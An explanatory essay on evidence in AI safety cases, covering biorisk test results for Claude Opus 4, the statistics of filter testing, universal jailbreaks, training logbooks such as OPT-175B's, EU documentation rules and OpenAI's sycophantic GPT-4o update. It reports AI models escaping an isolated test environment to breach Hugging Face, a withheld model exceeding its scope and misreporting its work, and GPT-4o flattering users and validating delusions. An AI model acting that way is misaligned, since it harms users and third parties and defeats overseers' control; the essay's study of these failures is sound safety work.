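|---|---|---|
| Heron gives an amateur little useful help | Amateurs with Heron planned hardly better than amateurs with a search engine | The amateurs used a weaker checkpoint |
| The filter blocks any dangerous help that Heron could give | The filter stopped all 60 dangerous requests that testers sent | The testers planned to send 300 |
| Thieves cannot copy Heron and run it without the filter | A security firm tried to break in and failed | The firm did not consider a dishonest employee |
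| The company would notice misuse and stop it | Staff found planted misuse within a day | The planted misuse was all in English |

The claim that Heron gives little useful help could support the top claim by itself. If Heron can't help an amateur, it hardly matters whether the filter works or whether a thief copies the model. But if the company can't show this, it has to rely on the other three sub-claims, and a serious flaw in any of them could defeat the argument. Anthropic was in this position with Claude Opus 4.

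### What 60 clean tests can support

The filter's record of 60 blocks in 60 tests sounds perfect, but a filter with a real weakness could achieve it by luck. Let *p* be the share of dangerous requests that get past the filter. If the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

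(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 60 clean tests, the company can claim with 95 per cent confidence only that at most 5 per cent of dangerous requests get through, whereas 300 clean tests would lower that limit to 1 per cent.

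A filter that misses one dangerous request in 50 would pass 60 tests without a failure about 30 per cent of the time, but would pass 300 only about 0.2 per cent of the time. The 240 unfinished tests are therefore the most likely to expose such a filter, and the company can't assume that they would have gone like the first 60. If one of the 60 had failed, the upper bound would be about 8 per cent.

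The calculation holds only under certain assumptions:

- The tests are independent. Sixty rewordings of one question count for little more than a single test.
- The tests are representative of the dangerous requests that users will send. If the testers began with the easy ones, the result is too flattering.
- The testers used the version of the model and filter that the company releases.
- The testers recognise a failure when they see one.

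Deliberate attackers break the assumptions about independence and representativeness. An attacker tries one wording after another, keeps whatever nearly works, and reuses or shares any wording that succeeds, so his requests aren't a random sample. Suppose a filter lets through one in 10,000 dangerous requests chosen at random. For someone who has found a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that reliably gets past the safeguards, the same filter's failure rate is close to 100 per cent. Evidence about attackers therefore has to come from people trying to break the system, and the useful measure is how much skill and time they need.

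### Anthropic's threshold and its test results

In 2025, Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sorted protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The company had released all its models before Claude Opus 4 under ASL-2, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 adds defences against sophisticated non-state attackers. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it applies to models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

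Anthropic's testers used two kinds of evaluation, which they called rule-out and rule-in. Any dangerous model should do well on a rule-out test, so a poor score is reassuring. A rule-in test is much harder, and a model that passes it has probably crossed the threshold. If a model does well on the rule-out tests but doesn't clearly pass a rule-in test, the results don't settle whether it has crossed the threshold.

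Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 gives these results for Opus 4 on the biological tests relevant to ASL-3:

| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Result for Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons-planning trial with human participants | Acceptable risk up to 2.8 times the control group's score; significant extra risk from 5 times | 2.53 times |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules the danger out; above 80% rules it in | 83% |
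| Long virology task 2 | Same as task 1 | 72% |
| Questions about biological weapons | Expert level on 27 of 33 | Better than experts on 17 |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above the threshold |
| Questions on laboratory research | Human level on all four sets | Human level on three |
| Designing DNA that evades screening by suppliers | One workable design that evades several screening methods | No workable design that evaded screening |

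These results conflict. Opus 4 scored above the rule-in threshold on one virology task, where testers counted the best of five attempts, but it did slightly worse than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on the weapons questions. Anthropic considered those scores unreliable because people had graded the answers by hand. The image questions added little evidence because Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts on them. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found the same problem across the field, with models quickly approaching perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk. Developers can no longer use such tests to rule out danger in a new model, and a high score does not prove that the model is dangerous.

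Biosecurity specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte also questioned the models for three days. They saw substantially more risk from Opus 4 in some parts of acquiring a weapon, but they also saw it make critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

### The uplift trial

The planning trial came closest to measuring the danger because it tested for "uplift", the improvement in people's performance when they have the model's help. Anthropic hired participants through two contractors, SepalAI and Mercor, and put them in groups of eight to ten. Each participant had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups also had a version of Claude without its safeguards, so that refusals would not hide how much the model could help. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

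| Group | Average score | Compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 times |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 times |

Deloitte scored the older Sonnet 3.7 at 1.53 times on the same rubric. Every participant in the trial had at least one critical failure, which suggests that none of the plans would have worked as written.

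Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below the 2.8 that Anthropic had set as the limit of acceptable risk. Anthropic still declined to clear the model, saying that the result was "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3". This was the right reading of such a small trial. Anthropic did not say whether the ± figures describe the spread between participants or the uncertainty of the average. If they describe the spread, and each group had nine people, a rough calculation gives a range of 1.8 to 3.6 for the true ratio. The range is wider if they describe the uncertainty of the average.

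No model could have reached the upper threshold of five times the control group's score. The control group scored 25 per cent, so a perfect score would have been only four times as high. Anthropic's alternative threshold was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a gap of 80 percentage points between the groups, it was also unreachable, because the largest possible gap was 75. The trial could therefore have cleared Opus 4, but it could hardly have shown that the model was over the threshold.

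Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and lists a trial for Anthropic but "None" for DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI. A company that never runs such a trial has no awkward result to explain in its system card, so a card without open questions does not necessarily mean the model is safer.

### What remained undetermined

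At launch, Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the ASL-3 threshold, and said it was still evaluating the model. It had ruled out only the need for ASL-4, the next level up. It was also unsure how a score on a written plan translates into real-world danger, and how much a lack of hands-on laboratory skill holds an amateur back.

Anthropic ran no chemical weapons evaluations of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American government institutes. The US National Nuclear Security Administration helped it test for nuclear and radiological risks, but Anthropic does not publish those results. It also withheld some biological thresholds and results as sensitive, though it shared its complete assessment with outside testing partners. The system card therefore left out some findings from completed tests, but these omissions do not explain the uncertainty over biological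 weapons, because Anthropic's own staff could see all the biological results and could not resolve it either.

### Acting as if the threshold had been crossed

Anthropic called ASL-3 a "precautionary, provisional action" for Opus 4 and kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2. It explained in *Activating ASL3 protections*, its announcement of the decision, that it must apply the higher level if a model reaches a threshold, or if the company has "not yet determined" that the model is sufficiently far below one. By that description, the unresolved tests were enough to require ASL-3, so Anthropic may have had less choice than its wording suggests. The rule is good because it puts the burden of proof on the developer and removes the reward for leaving a test unfinished.

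Anthropic could not show that its model gave amateurs little help, so any safety case had to rely on claims about its safeguards. The company trained separate AI models, called classifiers, to check prompts and answers in real time and block a narrow range of material on biological weapons. It paid outsiders to report universal jailbreaks and monitored conversations for any that the classifiers had missed. To protect the model from theft, it used more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

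The main argument for acting this way is that one possible mistake is much worse than the other. Applying ASL-3 unnecessarily would raise Anthropic's computing costs and block some biologists' legitimate questions, while failing to apply it to a model that needed it could contribute to a pandemic. Anthropic also wanted to practise with the protections before it was certain to need them, since it expected the early versions to have faults.

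A clear answer would probably have taken a long time to get. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* still described the protections as precautionary. It reported a 2024 laboratory pilot in which people with Claude did no better than people with only the internet. However, the pilot had eight participants and fairly basic tasks, and both groups did surprisingly well. Anthropic was helping to pay for a larger laboratory study. In February 2026, nine months after the release, the company described the evidence as still ambiguous and noted that stronger models come out before such studies are finished. Each month of delay therefore made the missing answer less relevant to the models in use.

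A good argument against Anthropic's approach is that precaution helps only if the safeguards work, and the published evidence that they did was incomplete. When testers reran the biology requests in their set of plainly harmful prompts, the new safeguards blocked every harmful answer. Anthropic did not say how many such requests there were, so readers can't use 3/*n* to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate, and simple prompts are weak evidence of how the safeguards hold up against determined attackers anyway. Anthropic had better evidence from its bug bounty and other red-teaming, which found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks. The company said it had identified effective fixes for them, and that finding a universal jailbreak takes experts significant effort.

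Anthropic also wrote the standard that it had to meet. On the day of the launch, a post titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. One change that month gives the charge some support. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), a revision effective on 14 May 2025 removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security has to cover. Anthropic disclosed the revision and called it minor, but a company that edits its own requirement shortly before having to meet it will attract suspicion even if the edit is sensible.

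Anthropic was clearly right to choose ASL-3 over ASL-2. It is less certain whether it should have released the model at all, because that depends on how well the classifiers withstand attackers, and Anthropic knew much more about this than its readers did.

### Shorter tests and earlier checkpoints at OpenAI

A developer with incomplete evidence can also decide to accept less evidence. On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. A current tester called this "reckless" and said that more powerful models required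 more caution.

The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had run one demanding test only on older, less capable models. In this test, specialists train a model further on dangerous material to find out how much it could do if misused. The Decoder points out that OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini, a newer reasoning model, included such a result only for GPT-4o. According to Outsource Accelerator, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the public deserved to know if the company was not keeping its commitment to such tests.

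Former employees also complained that OpenAI tested checkpoints and then released later versions. One called it bad practice for the company to release a different model from the one it had evaluated. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automated tests had made its work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" of speed and thoroughness.

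This defence is partly reasonable, because a computer can send 300 test prompts as easily as 60, so a shorter schedule need not mean fewer automated tests. But nobody can automate an uplift trial, in which people need two days to write a plan and experts then grade it. A laboratory study can't fit into a week either. If testers have only a few days, they will tend to run the quick tests, which no longer produce clear results about biological weapons.

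Outsiders couldn't verify OpenAI's claim about checkpoints, and Anthropic's experience is a reason to doubt it, though it may be true of OpenAI's own models. Anthropic found that checkpoints from different points in training had different strengths. Some were better at weapons-related tasks, and others at hacking or working independently. On one virology task, the final models scored higher than the versions without safeguards that Anthropic's staff had originally tested. Some of Anthropic's checkpoints may have been much further from the final model than OpenAI's were, but a developer still can't assume that the last stage of training leaves dangerous abilities unchanged.

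Anthropic dealt with this by also testing the final release candidates and giving its decision-makers a report that collected the scores from all the snapshots. In the uplift trial, however, the Sonnet 4 group used an earlier snapshot that was "likely less capable" than the released model, so the reassuring figure of 1.70 may be too low. Anthropic planned more tests but did not expect them to change its decision.

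### OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, by then the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation. It also fell short in how it reported its work to users. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and stopping it from giving up on difficult tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to giving up than earlier models.

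OpenAI had a clearer basis for its decision than Anthropic had with Opus 4, because OpenAI's tests had found a fault. It had also seen what such a fault can lead to when, over the summer, two models it was testing broke out of an isolated environment and breached another company, Hugging Face.

Holding back the model protected the public better than a late document or a provisional safeguard could have. But Jain's statement included no test results, so outsiders could not tell how far the model fell short of the required standard or whether earlier models would have met it. If GPT-6.1 Astra is never released, OpenAI may never publish a system card for it, and other companies may never see the evidence that led OpenAI to hold it back, which they could use to check their own models for the same fault.

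### Risk Reports and the move towards safety cases

Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because of its trouble with the biological threshold. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), published on 24 February, the company admitted that fixed capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade governments and competitors to act, but its own uncertainty weakened that case.

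The company had run into the same difficulty with a threshold for models that can do AI research. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said this judgement was more subjective than it would like. On 10 February 2026 it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, rather than rely only on the claim that the model was still some way below the threshold. This resembles its decision on Opus 4, except that the precaution was a written argument instead of a filter.

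Under the new policy, Anthropic regularly publishes Risk Reports. In each one, it must describe how its models could cause a catastrophe, the evidence about their abilities, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Each report is close to a safety case and covers all of Anthropic's public models and some that it uses only internally.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, requires a Risk Report every three to six months and states that these reports "will not be published with each new model release". Each report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication. If a report published on 31 January covers the models available on 1 January, a model released on 2 January might have to wait for the next report on 31 July, almost seven months after its release.

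Anthropic has reduced this gap in two ways. It still publishes system cards with new models, and it must publish a separate risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. But Anthropic decides what counts as significantly more capable, much as OpenAI decided that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. A series of modest improvements might never trigger a separate analysis, even if they added up to a large one.

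Outside review of the reports is also limited. The policy requires it only when a report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research and Anthropic has also redacted the public version so heavily that readers can't properly judge its conclusions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), welcomes the Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the new policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

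In 2025 Anthropic said it might remove Opus 4's provisional ASL-3 protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold. The company's July 2026 policy commits it to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that can help amateurs make chemical or biological weapons.

OpenAI has looked for a way to apply safety cases earlier. In May 2026, it published a Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) explaining how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. In September it went further, proposing to require a safety case before a frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at tasks, and developers use it to make models better at working independently. The Hugging Face breach is a good reason to start early, because the models did the damage while OpenAI was still testing them.

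A safety case for continuing a training run would be harder to write than one for a release, because the developer can't yet test the finished model. It can test only the latest checkpoint, and the purpose of continuing is to produce a more capable one. The developer would have to predict how much the model could change before the next round of tests, and show that its controls would still hold if the model changed more than predicted. Someone would also need the authority to stop the run if the safety case failed, even if that left expensive computers idle.

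## The OPT-175B logbook: what a training record preserves

Anyone writing a safety case for a training run needs to know what has happened in the run so far, but developers seldom publish that information. Meta did in May 2022, when it released OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter language model, along with the 114-page logbook its engineers kept while training it.

Meta built OPT-175B to roughly match GPT-3, which outsiders could use only through OpenAI's paid interface. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) explain in *OPT* that researchers could get the full model on request for non-commercial use. Besides a model card, the team published its code and logbook because it wanted to be "fully accountable for the development lifecycle". The team noted that earlier publications had generally left out such day-to-day details.

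### How the run went

*Has It Trained Yet?* (Teague, 2022) summarises a talk about the project by Susan Zhang, the paper's first author. Five engineers had about 1,000 GPUs for three months, and they calculated that training would take about 33 days without interruption. According to the course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, they spent the first month on about ten false starts, and a bug in the code that splits the model across GPUs ruined some of them.

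The main run used 992 Nvidia A100 GPUs. A reference page titled *OPT-175B* dates the run from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, or 63 calendar days. Hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts, and the engineers swapped out more than 100 machines. For each restart, they paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. The course notes quote typical entries, such as "We need to swap out 68", and a warning that idle machines cost $2,500 an hour.

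Later readers disagree about how much time the run lost to failures. Zhu, Sun and colleagues, in *Characterizing GPU Memory Errors*, cite the logbook for 18 lost days out of 54, or 33 per cent. The reference page estimates that the machines did useful work for 52 to 59 per cent of the time, a loss of 41 to 48 per cent. A survey, *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), puts the loss at 56 per cent. These readers probably counted different things, since a restart involves both waiting and repeating steps. The engineers wrote the logbook as a running diary, which explains events well but makes the lost time hard to add up.

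### One fault from symptom to result

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and engineers watch its "loss", a measure of how wrong the predictions are. The loss should fall slowly, but in OPT's run it sometimes shot up and stayed up, which engineers call a divergence.

Around a divergence, the team also saw the loss scaling factor fall to zero and the signals in the model's last layer surge. The training software multiplied the loss by this factor because the model's weights were 16-bit numbers, which save memory but can't represent very small or very large values. It reduced the factor whenever the resulting numbers got too large. According to Teague's notes, the trouble with the scaling factor often came first.

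The engineers reset the scaling factor, which stopped some divergences but not others. They also replaced AdamW, the algorithm that calculates each update to the weights, with a simpler one, but progress soon stalled and they switched back.

The engineers had more success when they both lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. They reasoned that the checkpoint had to come from before the trouble began, so they looked for one where the scaling factor was still at least 1 and after which the signals in the last layer would shrink. The run then recovered. They had planned to raise the learning rate over the first 2,000 steps and then lower it steadily, but they changed it by hand several times. Early in the run, they also lowered the cap on the size of each update from 1.0 to 0.3.

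Zhang and colleagues report only a correlation between the symptoms, which doesn't prove that the learning rate caused the divergences. Testing each change separately would have meant repeating parts of a very expensive run. Zhang said in her talk that the team settled most decisions by debate, without a formal process for experiments. The logbook is still useful because it records what the engineers believed when they made each change, even where they may have been wrong.

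*BloombergGPT* (2023), a paper on a language model for finance, has a shorter record, with exact step numbers that let an outsider follow each attempt. In the first version of the run, the gradient norm, a measure of how large a correction the model needs, began to climb after about 12,000 steps. The team went back to step 10,800, before the climb, and cut the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.00008. The norm climbed again, so the team continued from step 20,100 of the second version with a learning rate of 0.00006 and a tighter cap on updates.

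### What the weights and a finished card leave out

The released weights are the sum of the updates that the engineers kept, and nobody can separate that sum into the individual updates. The updates they discarded left nothing in the weights. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a set of open models, found that 69 per cent of the loss spikes in the first phase of its largest run happened on branches that the team later discarded. Someone with only the finished model would not know that those spikes had occurred.

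| Fact about the run | Released weights | Typical model card | Logbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and size of the layers | Yes | Often | Yes |
| Main sources of training data | No | In outline | Yes |
| Learning rate at each stage | No | Rarely | Yes |
| Changes that failed | No | No | Yes |
| Reason for each restart | No | No | Yes |

A careful developer could put more of this into a card or a paper, as Meta did, but only if someone wrote it down at the time. Zhang and colleagues had to estimate even the number of their own automatic restarts. They arrived at "70+" from the difference between the number of machines they had replaced and the number of restarts they had done by hand.

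A small gap in the notes can also make good data look wrong. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes a model trained in two runs whose step numbers overlap by 100. The first run ended at step 3,009, but an error corrupted the checkpoint from that step, so the second run started from step 2,909. Without that explanation, an auditor might reasonably suspect that someone had edited the logs.

The carbon emissions from developing a model also can't be worked out from the finished model. Zhang and colleagues estimated that developing OPT-175B emitted 75 tonnes of carbon dioxide, or about twice as much with experiments, smaller models and downtime included. Meta's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* points out that most companies leave the experimental phase out of such figures.

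### How a log supports later safety documents

Training logs matter for safety mainly because developers sometimes test one checkpoint and release another. The company behind Heron, the invented chatbot, did this with its refusal figures, which came from the 2 May checkpoint. A log of the next two weeks might look like this:

| Date | Log entry |
|---|---|
| 2 May | Saved step 80,000 and gave it to the evaluation team for refusal tests |
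| 4 May | Added 30,000 harmless questions that the model had wrongly refused, at the product manager's request |
| 11 May | Loss diverged at step 87,000; went back to step 84,000 and halved the learning rate |
| 16 May | Saved step 91,000; the head of training chose it for release |

With this log, whoever writes the system card can see that the refusal figures belong to step 80,000 and that the company released step 91,000. The refusal tests are the most urgent ones to repeat, because the new data logged on 4 May was meant to change how often the model refuses. The entry for 11 May matters if anyone tested the model at step 86,000, since that version is on a branch the company abandoned. The company also could not claim, when it published the card on 1 June, that it was unaware of a change it had logged on 4 May.

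Some developers already tie results to checkpoints in this way. *Reversible Foundations* gives its headline training loss for step 5,161, the checkpoint that its developers released. It reports the average over the last 100 steps, 1.78, instead of the lowest value in the run, which would have looked better but might have come from an unreleased checkpoint. Safety results also need to be tied to the released checkpoint, because a developer could otherwise pick the most reassuring score from several checkpoints.

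A log is also more convincing if outsiders can check it. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a run of 80,957 steps that engineering problems broke into seven segments. After each break, the developers resumed from an earlier checkpoint and repeated some steps. They confirmed that the repeated steps matched the originals by comparing hashes, which are short codes calculated from data and change if the data changes. A developer could likewise record the hash of every checkpoint it sends to testers and publish the hash of the one it releases. A match would show that the testers had the same model that was released.

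Logs of data changes can help explain harmful behaviour too. OPT-175B produced toxic text more often than GPT-3, and Zhang and colleagues suspected that the Reddit conversations in its training data contributed. They had already dropped parts of another dataset, partly because those parts made training unstable. A safety team that knows when the developer added each source can compare checkpoints from before and after, if the developer kept them.

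### Engineering notes, trade secrets and security

Nobody could have learned from OPT's logbook whether the model was safe, because a training run can go perfectly and still produce a dangerous model. The toxicity results came from separate tests, which support the team's view that the technology was "premature for commercial deployment" better than the restarts do. A developer that published a detailed training log but no evaluation report would leave readers unable to judge the model's safety.

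Companies also have commercial reasons to keep logs private. On the forum Hacker News, the user nharada called OPT's logbook "the true secret sauce", meaning the tricks for training a large model that companies rarely publish. Another user quoted an entry in which the engineers complained that their cloud provider "fat fingered and deleted our entire cluster". Few suppliers would want a customer to publish that. Engineers who expect the public to read their notes may also write less frankly.

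Sensitive details, such as the identity of that provider, are hard to remove. The main logbook refers to it only as "cloud" or "CSP" (cloud service provider), but the reference page on OPT-175B identifies it as Microsoft Azure, based on a companion logbook where the names of the same tools contain "azure". Knowing where a company keeps its weights could help someone steal them, which is a better reason for secrecy than embarrassment.

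These are good arguments against publishing a frontier model's complete training log, but they don't justify failing to keep one. A developer can show the full log to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement and publish the dates, checkpoint hashes and major changes. Those details would help competitors little, and readers need them to judge whether a test result applies to the released model.

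### Who publishes training records in 2026

Teague's notes describe the OPT-175B logbook as apparently the first that a large language model's team had released. That is doubtful, because a list of public logbooks in ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024) includes one that the research collaboration BigScience kept in 2021. The list has only six entries up to 2023, including BigScience's BLOOM, GLM-130B and BloombergGPT. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of language models, still described complete logbooks as being released "on rare occasions".

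Open projects now publish more of this material, though often in a different form. The research institute Ai2 releases intermediate checkpoints, training data and code for its OLMo models, so outsiders can test earlier stages of a model themselves. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* link experiments to their online discussions and charts, and some include a written conclusion. This makes the reason for a choice easier to find than it is in the 114-page OPT-175B logbook.

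Public records also let one project correct another's findings. *K2-V2* (2025) reported that instability was concentrated in the first 30 per cent of training, and recommended going back to a checkpoint only after wide loss spikes, since narrow ones often correct themselves. *K2-Horizon* later found spikes throughout training. In six runs that held the learning rate at its peak, only 43 to 67 per cent of spikes came in the first 40 per cent of training. In a seventh run, where the rate gradually fell, the share was 91 per cent. An engineer who relied on the earlier finding and watched less closely after the first third of a run could have missed many later spikes.

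Closed developers disclose much less about their frontier models. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and training method, citing competition and safety. Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro covered training only briefly.

Some large companies do publish totals of training failures. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) collects several. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, about one every three hours. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, detected 38,236 explicit failures in three months on 9,600 GPUs. These totals help engineers who design data centres, but they don't show which checkpoint the company tested or what it changed afterwards.

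### What Annex XI requires

The EU's AI Act makes some training records compulsory. Annex XI lists the technical documentation that developers of general-purpose models must keep up to date and give to the AI Office or national authorities on request. It includes:

- the design of the model and its training process, with the key choices, the reasons for them and the assumptions behind them;
- the type and origin of the training, testing and validation data, and how the developer selected and cleaned it;
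- the computing power used, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption.

For models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, developers must also document their evaluation methods and results, any adversarial testing, and any adaptations such as fine-tuning. This documentation is separate from the Model Report under the EU's code of practice. Developers of open-source models don't have to produce the Annex XI documentation unless their models pose systemic risk.

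Annex XI's requirement to give reasons for key choices comes closest to what OPT's engineers wrote down each day. A developer could meet it by summarising a good log, but without one would have to rely on its engineers' memories. But the annex does not explicitly require a dated log, a list of restarts or the checkpoint behind each test result. A regulator that wants to know whether a developer tested the model it released will have to ask for those records specifically, and the developer may not have kept them.

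## Changes after release: the GPT-4o update and advance plans for medical devices

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to keep the documentation listed in Annex XI up to date. This work continues after release because companies keep changing their models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company had tested the update, but not for flattery, and had told users very little about what had changed. In the United States, makers of medical devices can agree on some future changes with the regulator in advance. Part of this method would work for chatbots.

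### Why an accurate card goes out of date

A system card describes a model with particular settings at a particular time. A developer can change any of these parts without changing the product's name:

- the weights, through further training;
- the system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation;
- the tools, such as web search or a memory of earlier chats;
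- the filters that block dangerous requests and answers.

Training new weights takes days or weeks, but an engineer can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, and the change can reach every user the same day.

Filters alone can greatly change a test result. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes an attack on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of three models the company released in July 2026. The attack used a universal jailbreak to get the model to carry out a set of cybersecurity tasks. It succeeded 83.0 per cent of the time with blocking switched off, 10.0 per cent with OpenAI's initial safeguards, and never after OpenAI strengthened them. A card with the 10 per cent figure would have overstated the attack's success rate a week later, and the figure of zero would be too low if OpenAI ever loosened the safeguards.

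A change record keeps the card usable by linking each change to the tests it affects. It should give the date, the reason, the approver and the repeated tests. It also needs the exact names of the versions before and after the change, so that readers can tell which version a score belongs to. The record should list the tests that the developer chose not to repeat and any objections from people who tried the new version. It should also name the version to go back to if the change turns out badly.

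### Five days in April 2025

OpenAI published two accounts of the GPT-4o update. The short one, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared late on 29 April, according to VentureBeat (2025). The longer one, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and gives most of these dates:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins to release the update |
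| Friday 25 April | All ChatGPT users have it |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving and edits the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | OpenAI publishes its first account |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its second account |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on 29 April that free users already had the old version back and that paying users would get it later that day (The Decoder, 2025).

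Researchers call this kind of flattery sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. Users also reported that ChatGPT had supported what VentureBeat called "outright delusions and destructive ideas". OpenAI admitted that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. The company raised concerns about mental health and emotional dependence. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and many asked it for personal advice.

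### How separate improvements combined badly

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals that score each answer. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also made other changes, including to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

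A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose training scores each answer on quality and popularity, and *w* is the weight on quality:

score = *w* × quality + (1 − *w*) × popularity

Suppose an honest answer scores 8 for quality and 5 for popularity, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If quality has weight *w* and popularity has weight 1 − *w*, the honest answer scores higher overall whenever *w* is above two-thirds. Now suppose *w* starts at 0.9 and three changes each lower it by 0.1. Any one change leaves *w* at 0.8, and the honest answer still wins by 7.4 to 6.6. All three lower *w* to 0.6, and the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8. OpenAI did not publish its real weights, and its system has more signals than this one, but the example shows why a developer has to test the combined model even if each change has passed its own test.

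### The tests OpenAI ran and the one it lacked

OpenAI did test the combined model. Its usual process began with automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experienced staff then chatted with the model, a step the company calls a "vibe check". Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly checked how the model handled malicious requests and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. The last step was an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version and OpenAI compared their reactions with those of other users.

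The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and others worried about its tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but nobody had told the testers to look for it, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. The company was researching emotional reliance and mirroring, but had not yet turned that work into tests that a model must pass before launch.

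Managers therefore had to choose between good test results and a few testers' unease. They released the model because users had liked it, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call". The decision is understandable, since a company that let vague feelings stop a launch would release very little. It is harder to defend because a flattering model was almost certain to do well in the A/B test, whose measures included the same thumbs-up ratings that the training had just begun to reward. The testers were the only people in the process likely to notice that users were enjoying something bad for them.

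OpenAI could also have run a fairly quick test to measure the behavior that made the testers uneasy. For example, it could have shown the model 200 weak business plans, once as the user's own idea and once as a stranger's, and counted how often the model praised a plan only when it was presented as the user's. Sycophancy was a known risk. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged it.

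### A change record written after the fact

The first account blamed a focus on "short-term feedback" and promised better training, more guardrails and more testing by users. It did not mention the missing test or the testers' doubts. The programmer Simon Willison had called it "relatively thin", and in Willison (2025) he welcomed the second one, comparing it to a good post-mortem of a technical outage. From the two accounts together, a reader can fill in most of a change record:

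| Entry | What OpenAI disclosed |
|---|---|
| Change | A new reward signal from user ratings, with changes to memory, data and other parts |
| Reason | To make the model's personality "more intuitive and effective" |
| Approver | Not named |
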